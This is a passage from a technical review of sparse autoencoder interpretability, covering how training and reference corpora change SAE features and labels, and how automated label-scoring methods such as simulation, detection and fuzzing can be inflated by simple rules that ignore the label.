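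van der Ben and colleagues found something that looks like this kind of sampling noise. The scores of individual features were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two corpora of general web text. They argue that features specialised for one kind of text can't explain the instability between such similar corpora. The Pile also contains code and academic papers, so some of it may still come from content. But a researcher who gets a different label from a second corpus shouldn't assume that the *kind* of text is responsible. Drawing a second sample from the first corpus would be a cheap check.

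Unlike the triggers in the example, real triggers vary in how strongly they activate the unit. If B usually gives 6 but occasionally gives 10, a few unusual cases of B will stay in the top ten however large the corpus is. A larger corpus gives a better estimate of what activates the unit most strongly, but its strongest examples may be less typical of the text that usually activates the unit.

### When the unit has changed as well as the label

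In all these cases, the unit stays the same and only its strongest examples change. But two SAEs trained on different text may not have the same units to label. Feature 500 in one SAE has no special connection to feature 500 in the other, and a concept with its own feature in one may not have one in the other.

The clearest comparison of web text with chat is an interim forum report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical.

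The researchers then looked for features related to refusing harmful requests. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", computed by subtracting the model's average vector at the end of harmless instructions from its average vector at the end of harmful ones. The researchers tried to rebuild this direction from each SAE's features. A single feature from the chat-trained SAE matched it more closely than 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE did.

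They also read the exemplars of the three features from each SAE that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. Two of the chat-trained SAE's features responded to the formatting markers at the end of harmful requests, and the third responded to those at the end of harmless ones. The Pile-trained SAE had a similar feature for harmless requests. Its other two responded to markers that often came at the end of the chatbot's replies and to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its closest match to the refusal direction seemed to be a broader feature for mentions of harm, which often responded to words such as "bomb".

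The difference affected the model's behaviour when the researchers removed one feature's direction at a time from its activations and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the closest match from the chat-trained SAE reduced refusals more than removing the one from the Pile-trained SAE. The training text also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model, which hadn't been trained as a chatbot, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model.

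The study used one small model and a single SAE per corpus, and the researchers call their reading of the features shallow. They also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that set an SAE's starting weights. This is a serious gap because the seed alone can change which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B's activations on the same text, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Some of the difference between the two Qwen dictionaries would probably have appeared even if both had learned from the Pile.

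Another forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, separates the effect of training text from that of the random seed in GPT-2 small. A feature counted as shared if the other SAE had one with a sufficiently similar direction. With dictionaries of 12,288 features, SAEs that differed only in their seed shared about 55% of their features. Those trained on different corpora shared between 6% (TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, against the web corpus RedPajama) and 29% (the Pile against RedPajama). The matching rule allows several features to match the same one, which inflates all the percentages, and the experiments cover only one old model. Still, the comparison between seeds, which the Qwen study lacks, suggests that training text has an effect of its own.

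The most likely reason is how often each concept appears in the training text. An SAE has a limited number of features, and representing a common concept well reduces its training loss more than representing a rare one well. The Qwen researchers suspect that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a feature for them, while text that mentions harm was common enough. Korznikov and colleagues saw the same bias in artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs recovered mainly the most frequent ones. Three designs found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%.

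If frequency is the problem, more text about a subject should produce more features for it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with an SAE for Gemma 2B. They trained one copy further on ordinary web text and another on 13.9 million tokens chosen from the same web corpus for their similarity to physics papers. The physics copy had features for more of the rare words in physics papers, many of them technical terms. Both copies started with the same weights, so those can't explain the difference. A similar experiment with toxic text gave similar results. Word coverage is only a rough measure of concept coverage.

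*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the reconstruction errors of SAEs trained on clinical text with those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. On clinical text, the general SAEs left more errors that were linearly predictable from the model's vectors, which suggests that a dictionary could have captured that structure. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors with less of this structure.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a theory of why training text has this effect. They assume that a model builds each vector by adding up a few concepts from one fixed set. Under that assumption, and with a suitable limit on how many features are active at once, they prove that a small SAE approximately recovers the concepts most common in its training text. A larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. Two SAEs trained on different text should therefore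 share the concepts common in both.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. SAEs trained on five different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, depending on the pair. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, usually gave no overlap and never more than 15%. If the theory is right, the training corpus determines which of the model's existing concepts an SAE finds. Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical. They conclude from the variation between seeds that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Embedding models also differ from chat models, so Peng and colleagues' result may not hold for the features people usually label.

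Some evidence suggests that the choice of training text matters less in other models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that further training Gemma Scope SAEs on chat text raised the similarity between the true refusal direction and the SAE's reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The original SAEs had therefore already captured most of the direction, and their overall reconstruction errors were similar to those of the retrained versions.

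Training on specialised text may also make an SAE's features less reproducible. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, measured how many features SAEs share across seeds when trained on different kinds of text. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model without instruction training, the SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, about 22% with two instruction datasets, and 13% with a third. They attribute the drop to text unlike anything the model had learned to handle. The effect isn't consistent, since three of the four training texts gave almost the same result, about 71%, in the smaller Pythia 1.4B. But someone who trains an SAE on a narrow corpus should check whether a second seed produces the same features before relying on their labels.

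A researcher can tell whether a label or the unit itself has changed by varying one corpus at a time. If a new reference corpus gives a feature in the same SAE a different label, only the label has changed. Training a new SAE on different text while keeping the reference corpus fixed may change the features themselves. The Qwen researchers did this, drawing the exemplars for both SAEs from about 4 million tokens of chat. This makes the comparison fair for refusal, but the labels may be poor general descriptions of the Pile-trained features. For example, a feature that responds most strongly to chemistry textbooks would have had to get its label from whatever chemistry people discussed with a chatbot.

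## How automated labels are written and scored

A label taken from an unrepresentative corpus would do less harm if a routine test exposed it. Most automated labels come with a score that measures how well a reader who has only the label can predict the unit's activations. The usual scoring methods descend from the one OpenAI published in May 2023 with its labels for GPT-2 XL. The measure is sensible, but a high score is weaker evidence for a label than it appears, partly because simple rules that ignore the label can also score well.

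### Explain, simulate, score

The model under study is GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 is both the explainer, which writes the label, and the *simulator*, which predicts activations from the label.

To label a neuron, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the excerpts that most strongly activated the neuron, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 returned a short description. Cunningham and colleagues later adopted this method. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the OpenAI paper, reports that strongly activating excerpts worked better than random ones for writing labels.

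To test a label, OpenAI gave the simulator the label and a passage with every token's activation marked as unknown. For each token, the simulator assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The simulated activation was the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator put half the probability on 6 and half on 8, for example, the simulated activation was 7. This step requires access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use the weaker model as their simulator.

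The simulation score is the correlation between the two sets of activations. For each token, let $d$ be the difference between its real activation and the average real activation over all the tokens in all the passages. Let $\hat{d}$ be the same difference for the simulated activations. With sums over every token, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum d\,\hat{d}}{\sqrt{\sum d^2 \times \sum \hat{d}^2}}$$

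The score is 1 when the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

### An example with five tokens

Suppose a unit responds to words about courts, and three explainers have given it different labels. The numbers are invented.

| | The | judge | left | the | court | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | |
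| Simulated from "words about courts" | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Simulated from "the word *court*" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.79 |
| Simulated from "verbs" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

For the first label, the real and simulated activations both average 3. The real ones differ from that average by −3, 3, −3, −3 and 6, and the simulated ones by −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 57. The squared differences add up to 72 and 56, so the score is $57/\sqrt{72 \times 56}$, or about 0.90.

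Because the score is a correlation, it depends on the pattern of the simulated activations but not on their overall level. Halving all of them would leave the score unchanged.

The second label scores 0.79 even though it misses "judge". Large activations contribute most to a correlation, so a label that covers only a unit's strongest trigger can score well. The procedure also shows the explainer the passages with the strongest triggers, which makes such partial labels likely.

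### What the first scores looked like

OpenAI also tried a more direct test, *ablation scoring*. It replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with the simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron's mean activation}}$$

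where Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, supplies the size of each change. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than holding the neuron at its mean scores 0. Ablation scoring is expensive. OpenAI found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of its results. It also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, in case some labels were helping the simulator in ways that no human reader could follow.

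Most of the labels scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons, OpenAI found just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, and it didn't consider most of those very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each label based on the neuron's activations on them.

Scores rose much further when OpenAI adjusted the unit to suit the label. It started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 label each one, and shifted the direction so that its real activations came closer to the simulated ones. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. The score therefore measures how well a label and a unit match, and a researcher can produce a good match by adjusting the unit, whether or not the model uses the resulting direction.

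OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label might do very poorly on text unlike the text used to find it, because the label only describes a correlation. The BERT study had already shown the same problem with labels written by people.

### Strong passages, random passages or both

A score also depends on the passages for which the simulator has to predict activations. Most units are inactive on most text, so a random sample of passages, though representative of the corpus, may not activate the unit at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Ten random passages of 64 tokens each would have about a 94% chance of containing neither. The real activations would then all be zero, so the correlation would be undefined and the label would not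 be tested.

OpenAI therefore reported a second score, *top-and-random*, which mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. Cunningham and colleagues used five strongly activating and five random fragments, a total of only 640 tokens per feature. They thought random passages alone would be better with a large enough sample, but a random sample of this size would rarely contain a strong activation for any but the most common features.

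Both kinds of score are biased. In a top-and-random set, half the passages contain large activations and most of the others contain small ones or none, so a simulator can score fairly well by telling the two halves apart. Random-only scores tend to be too low, because a small sample usually misses the rare, strong activations that the label describes. The correlation then depends on weak activations, which may have little to do with the label.

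Cunningham and colleagues recomputed their scores using only random passages, to check whether the strong passages explained their SAE features' good results. The scores fell substantially, as they had for OpenAI's neurons, but the SAE features still scored higher than individual entries of the model's vectors, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage was clearest in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues think that random-only scoring understates the advantage, because SAE features activate on less text than the alternatives, so a small sample lowers their scores more.

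This is decent evidence that the comparison between methods holds when the scoring set changes, but it gives much less reason to trust individual labels. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19 even with top-and-random scoring, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, though both sound like reasonable things for a feature to represent. A third label, for the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55.

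Cunningham and colleagues also found that individual entries of the model's vectors were no more interpretable than random directions. BERT's neurons and random directions had also been about equally interpretable, but in that study people judged them by reading whole sentences. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict activations token by token, so the result may also hold for token-level units of this kind. Their experiment does not test whether the units' labels change with the corpus, because all the passages came from OpenWebText.

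Cunningham and colleagues drew the random passages in that study only from fragments where the feature's activation varied, which excluded any fragment where it stayed at zero. An overly broad label makes most of its mistakes on those excluded fragments. For example, the label "food" for a feature that responds only to bread would do badly on passages about soup, but the test would leave those passages out.

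*Recall* is the share of a unit's activating inputs that the label covers, and *precision* is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of vision models, points out that a check against the strongest inputs measures only recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that labels for GPT-2 XL neurons can have poor precision even when their simulation scores are high. OpenAI released passages from several ranges of each neuron's activation, as well as the strongest and the random ones, so some wider checks are possible with its data.

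### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which becomes expensive for large dictionaries. The research group EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, while its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Two cheaper scores, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024, helped to make this possible. Both replace the simulator with a judge, a language model that answers yes-or-no questions:

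- In *detection*, the judge reads the label and an unmarked passage and decides whether the unit activates anywhere in the passage.
- In *fuzzing*, some of the passage's tokens carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

For the unit in the five-token example, a detection question would show "The judge left the court" and the label "words about courts". A fuzzing question would show the same sentence with "judge" and "court" marked. The correct answer to both is yes. The test also includes passages that don't activate the unit, and fuzzing marks arbitrary tokens in them.

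A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active passages answered yes} + \text{share of silent passages answered no}\big)$$

A judge that always answers yes gets 0.5, however many of the passages are active. A perfect judge gets 1.

Fuzzing should test a label at the level of tokens, but how strictly it does so depends on the silent passages. Suppose a unit activates only on the "v." between the names in a court case, and its label is "court cases". If the silent passages are random web text, almost none of them will concern court cases, so the judge can reject them by subject and the label will score well even though it doesn't mention "v.". Silent passages from other legal writing would be a harder test, because the judge would need to know which tokens in a legal text activate the unit.

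Rare features cause the same difficulty for these scores as for simulation. Zhang and Wang note that if a feature isn't active in any of the test passages, yes-or-no questions can't test its label. Someone has to find active passages and add them to the test, usually from the same corpus as the exemplars. If that corpus contained plenty of philosophy and no travel writing, the feature for Socrates and Los Angeles might get the label "Socrates", which would then pass the test easily.

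### High scores from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on untrained models. These models haven't learned any concepts, so if their features score as highly as a trained model's, a high score isn't good evidence that an SAE has found learned concepts.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all of a trained model's weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix the same. In a second, they did this but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. A third version was Pythia at the start of training. For each layer they examined, they trained a separate SAE on 100 million tokens of web text and drew 100 of its features for scoring.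 Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them.

Heap and colleagues created a case in which the labels ought to fail. They kept a trained model's weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The model therefore received a different vector for each occurrence of the word "court", and no feature could respond to the word consistently.

They scored fuzzing with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge is more confident about a randomly chosen active passage than about a randomly chosen silent one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while those for the version with inconsistent token vectors stayed close to 0.5. The result held with ten times as much training text and with SAEs of different sizes.

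Many of the labels for the random models may well have been correct. A random network still gives the word "court" a consistent vector, and an SAE can learn a feature that activates on that vector. The label "the word *court*" would be accurate and easy to score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the random models, it tended to fall on only one or a few. In the trained models, it spread over more tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if those features represent more abstract concepts.

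Heap and colleagues' result is about averages, and it means that a high average score is no evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. It doesn't show that the labels for trained models are wrong, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with nearly fixed random directions also scored almost as well as ordinary ones, but the language model in that experiment was trained.

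The overlap also depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier work had found a clear difference for single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and one corpus, so the result may not hold for current models. But anyone who quotes an average score as evidence for a new SAE should first run the same test on a randomised copy of the model.

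### Scoring well without reading the label

The random models raise doubts about what we can infer about a unit from a good score. In the October preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a good score requires the label at all. Chen looks for simple rules that use neither the label nor the words of the passage, and compares their scores with those of language models given both.

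The analysis starts by splitting the simulation score into two parts:

$$r = \underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat{\eta}^2}}_{\text{within passages}} + \underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}}_{\text{between passages}}$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations. $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and simulated passage averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and simulated activations after subtracting each passage's average. The first part of the score rises when a simulator finds the right tokens within a passage, and the second rises when it finds the right passages.

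Adding a second passage to the five-token example shows the difference. Suppose the passage is "bread with butter and jam", the unit does not activate on it, and a simulator given any of the three labels correctly predicts zero for every word. The label "words about courts" now scores 0.92, with 0.66 coming from within passages and 0.26 from between them. The wrong label "verbs" improves from −0.40 to −0.16 because the only passage with a verb is also the only one that activates the unit. A rule that predicts 1 for every word of the first passage and 0 for every word of the second scores 0.49, even though it predicts the same value for "the" and "court".

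Chen applied this analysis to 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's public data, which include GPT-4's simulated activations. For each neuron, the files list the five passages that activate it most strongly before the random ones. This order allows a very simple rule that predicts 1 throughout the first five passages and 0 throughout the rest. Chen also scored the labels with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

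| Method | Information used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 simulator | Label and passage | 0.160 |
| Jev | Label and passage | 0.197 |
| Jev with shuffled labels | Another neuron's label, and the passage | 0.017 |
| 1 for the first five passages, 0 for the rest | Order of the passages in the file | 0.227 |
| Each passage's true average | Real activations, averaged by passage | 0.288 |

The rule based on order outscored GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons. The comparison favored the rule, since GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. It shows that, on this benchmark, knowing which passages activate a neuron most strongly raises the score more than everything GPT-4 got from the label and the text. It doesn't suggest that GPT-4 cheated or ignored the label. The last row gives the highest possible score for a method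 that makes the same prediction for every token in a passage.

Jev's score depended on the labels, since it fell almost to zero when Chen swapped them between neurons. But most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 (0.027 of 0.037) came from telling passages apart. Jev had no detectable lead in rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations.

The between-passage part matters for labels that depend on the corpus, because a label can score well on it by naming the subject the strongest passages share. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that this shared subject may come from where the corpus lies in the model's vector space, in which case it can change with the corpus. The label would still score well on held-out passages from the same corpus. For example, "song titles" would probably separate the Quora questions that most activated BERT's neuron 221 from random Quora questions, although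 the label gives no information about the neuron's behaviour on Wikipedia or novels.

Chen found a different shortcut in fuzzing by analysing 1,001 past tests that Neuronpedia stores for an SAE on GPT-2 small, covering 500 randomly chosen features. The active passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had judged the same passages averaged 0.838.

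The 0.979 score depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the software's code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen also had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the silent passages were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges could be due to chance. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in silent passages and 1.9 in active ones. It scored 0.969, and this score doesn't depend on where the marks in the silent passages fall. The main finding is therefore probably right even if the first rule's exact score is wrong.

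It is less clear whether the judges used either shortcut. Each judge had only 16 passages on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the judges rarely made the same mistake. They tended to be more accurate on features for which counting the marks worked well. They may have noticed the number of marks, or some features may just be easier for everyone. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens would activate a feature in the stored passages. Without labels, it reached 83% of its score with labels.

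Chen found that EleutherAI's current scoring software always marked the same position in silent passages, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The software also tested each label on 50 active passages, 10 of which the explainer had already been shown, so a label might fit those 10 because the explainer wrote it to fit them.

Chen, the paper's only author, reports no affiliation with Jev's maker and no funding from it. The results that matter most here don't rely on Jev, since anyone with OpenAI's files can recompute the 0.227 and the 0.288, and the split of the correlation is standard mathematics. The results for Jev are harder to check because the company hasn't disclosed Jev's design or training data. That data might include OpenAI's labels and activations, which have been public since 2023.

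One of Chen's experiments suggests that scoring can work when the test passages don't reveal the answer. Chen cut 64-token passages from OpenWebText for 49 of the GPT-2 small features, placing the strongest activation at a random position in each. No single position rule scored above 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of its score came from finding the right tokens within a passage. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

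Jev's scores had been higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages, at 0.478, but those passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and silent text, so the centring may not explain the whole drop. The two sets of scores ranked the features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so scores from one pipeline may still be useful for comparing its features even when their absolute values mean little. With 49 features from a single SAE, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in the ranking. It also used only web text, so a label that scored well could still fail on conversations, code or legal documents.

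## How much scores and rankings move when the corpus changes

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the kind of text by labelling and scoring the same SAE features on four corpora. The scores of individual features barely agreed from one corpus to the next. But scores also changed when the researchers picked different examples from a single corpus, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the kind of text.

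### The same features on four corpora

The features came from two SAEs trained on the Pile, one with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M, a small model, and one with 65,536 for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The researchers sampled features at random, aiming for about 250 active ones per model, and searched for the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly in four corpora: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. They chose corpora that vary in how closely they resemble the SAEs' training data.

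Gemini Flash, a small Google model, wrote a label from each set of passages and then acted as the judge. The researchers computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity* scores. For purity, the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the label's concept, and the score is high if the passages that express it also activate the feature most.

Other experiments kept to the Pile and varied one thing at a time. One drew the ten examples at random from the 100 strongest passages, five times. Another replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. A third used three rewordings of each label that kept its meaning.

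In the corpus experiment, the exemplars and test passages for each label came from the same corpus. A feature's Wikipedia score therefore measures how well its Wikipedia label fits Wikipedia text. The experiment did not score the Pile labels on Wikipedia, so it does not show whether those labels also fit Wikipedia text.

### Measuring agreement

Intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from stable differences between features:

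$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features that persists across conditions, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when conditions change. In this invented example, four features have one set of scores on one corpus and two possible sets on another.

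| Feature | First corpus | Second corpus, similar scores | Second corpus, reshuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with the first corpus | | 0.96 | 0 |

With the similar scores, the variance between features is 0.06 and the variance within them is 0.0025, so the ICC is 0.06/0.0625, or 0.96. With the reshuffled scores, a feature's score on the first corpus doesn't help predict its score on the second, and the ICC is 0. The average is 0.5 in every column, so averages alone don't show the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good.

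Researchers often want only the best-scoring features, so the study also compared top-ten lists. The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two top-ten lists share three features, 17 features appear in at least one list, and the index is 3/17, or 0.18. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $N$ would have an index of about $k/(2N-k)$, which is 0.027 for ten features out of 190. The *lift* is the observed index divided by this chance value, so a lift of 1 means the lists agree no better than random ones. For the two lists above, the lift is about 6.5.

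### What happened to individual features

This table gives the ICC for simulation and detection. Each row changes only one part of the procedure.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.414 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.435 | 0.747 | 0.846 |
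| Wording of the label | 0.860 | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.926 |

A feature's simulation score on one corpus is almost no help in predicting its score on another. Detection scores are more consistent across corpora, especially for Apertus, but their consistency is still poor by the researchers' standard. Consistency is also low for purity (0.122 and 0.110) and fuzzing (0.076 and 0.018).

Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the label's wording changed (ICCs of 0.240 and 0.267). Van der Ben and colleagues infer that fuzzing responds to wording more than to meaning. The ICCs are probably also low because fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5. If hardly any label does better than guessing, there are few stable differences between features, which lowers the ICC.

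The averages moved much less than the individual scores. In Pythia, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. The mean simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile, 0.674 on C4, 0.663 on Wikipedia and 0.567 on code. The drop on code is noticeable, but someone comparing the other three means would reasonably conclude that the method works about equally well on those corpora, and would not see that the individual scores had been reshuffled.

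The top-ten lists for simulation hardly overlapped. Van der Ben and colleagues report a lift of 0.68 between the Pile and C4 in both models, which is below chance. But a single pair of corpora can't produce that number. With about 190 features, two lists have a lift of 0 if they share no features and 1.95 if they share one, with nothing in between. The reported figure is more likely an average over all six pairs of corpora, for which their full results give 0.68 in Pythia and 0.97 in Apertus. Averages that low mean that at least half of the pairs had no feature in common.

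The data also don't support calling the overlap "below chance". The 95% interval for the Pythia figure runs from 0 to 2.63, so the overlap could be somewhat better or worse than chance, though it is very unlikely to be high.

For detection, the lift was 4.34 in Pythia and 9.22 in Apertus, or about two and four shared features out of ten. Even these numbers are uncertain because of ties. Each detection score comes from yes-or-no answers on ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, so it can take only 21 values. Many of the 190 features must therefore tie, and the top ten then depends partly on how the software orders tied features.

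The researchers also compared three SAE designs while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. In Pythia, the design accounted for 2% of the variance in simulation scores that they attributed to all these choices, the corpus for 38%, and the draw for 50%. (They give 59% for the draw in the text but 50% in the full table.) The design's largest share was 15%, for detection scores in Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. If two papers report different scores for two kinds of SAE and used different corpora, the corpora could easily be the reason.

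### Features that were silent on Wikipedia

Some features had no score on one or more corpora because they never activated there. Of the 300 Pythia features in the sample, 258 activated at least once on the Pile, 236 on C4, 223 on code and 215 on Wikipedia. Every feature that activated on any corpus also activated on the Pile, so 43 features that a researcher could have labelled using the Pile would have looked dead on Wikipedia.

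The comparison covers only the 190 Pythia features that activated on all four corpora, which excludes the features that depend most on the type of text. If the researchers had given features a score of zero on any corpus where they didn't activate, the agreement between corpora might have looked even worse.

Only 143 of the 258 features active on the Pile activated on ten or more passages, and the proportions were similar for the other corpora and for Apertus. The explainer therefore wrote over two-fifths of the Pile labels from fewer than ten passages, sometimes perhaps from one or two. These counts are low because the samples were small. A larger search should give steadier labels, so the ICC values here may be lower than larger pipelines would get, but nobody appears to have checked.

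### A specialised feature or a noisy score

A low ICC across corpora may mean that a feature is specific to one domain. A feature that responds to Python indentation, for example, should get a good label from GitHub and a poor one from Wikipedia, and that difference reflects the feature itself. A low ICC may also mean that the score is so noisy that it would have changed even if the corpus had stayed the same.

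van der Ben and colleagues accept that specialisation probably explains some of the instability. They had expected the least similar corpora to produce the largest differences in score, and mostly they didn't, which is better evidence for noise than the instability between the Pile and C4 alone.

Sorting the features into general and specialised ones before scoring them could separate the two readings. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) does something like this for another purpose, filtering out features that reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse to isolate those that belong to a subject. If specialisation were the main cause of the low ICC, the general features should keep their scores across corpora while the specialised ones changed.

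In the experiment with repeated draws, the corpus stayed the same and the ICC for simulation was still about zero, which points to noise, but the draws don't seem to have been independent random choices for each feature. If they had been, the average scores, taken over 239 features in Pythia and 159 in Apertus, should have differed by only a few hundredths between draws. They ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 in Pythia and from −0.128 to 0.459 in Apertus, and ranking the five draws by average score gave the same order in both models. Something must have shifted the scores of all the features together. The software may, for example, have used the same random seed for every feature and so picked passages of the same rank for every feature in a given draw.

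Such a shift lowers the version of the ICC that the researchers used for draws. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call that version "invalid and misleading" when there is a systematic difference between conditions. Removing the shift with the published averages and standard deviations gives an ICC of roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still very poor, so the conclusion that individual simulation scores are unreliable holds, but the negative values don't mean much.

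The simulation scores may also be noisier here than in other studies. The paper describes a prediction for every token, as in OpenAI's method, but its printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If the researchers used that prompt, each score is a correlation over a few numbers and could change a lot by chance. The score would also measure only how well a label picks out the right passages. Chen found that this part of the score was the easiest to get without reading the label.

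For detection, the draws mostly show that the scores varied little. Their standard deviation across features was about 0.05, which is how much a single different answer on an active or silent passage changes a score. The ICC of 0.071 is very low, but a typical feature might have moved only from 0.60 to 0.65.

We also can't use the draws to measure how much of the corpus effect is noise, because the corpus experiment used the ten strongest passages, while each draw took ten from the strongest hundred. A fairer control would take two separate samples of 10,000 passages from the Pile and run the whole corpus experiment on both. If scores differed as much between the two samples as between the Pile and Wikipedia, noise would be enough to explain the effect. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to think that noise accounts for a large part of the effect in samples this small, and that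 the rest could be specialisation.

### Whether the labels changed too

The researchers considered a less demanding check, comparing the labels and assuming that similar labels have similar scores. They rejected it because the labels looked similar in every condition while the scores varied. Similar labels can indeed have very different scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

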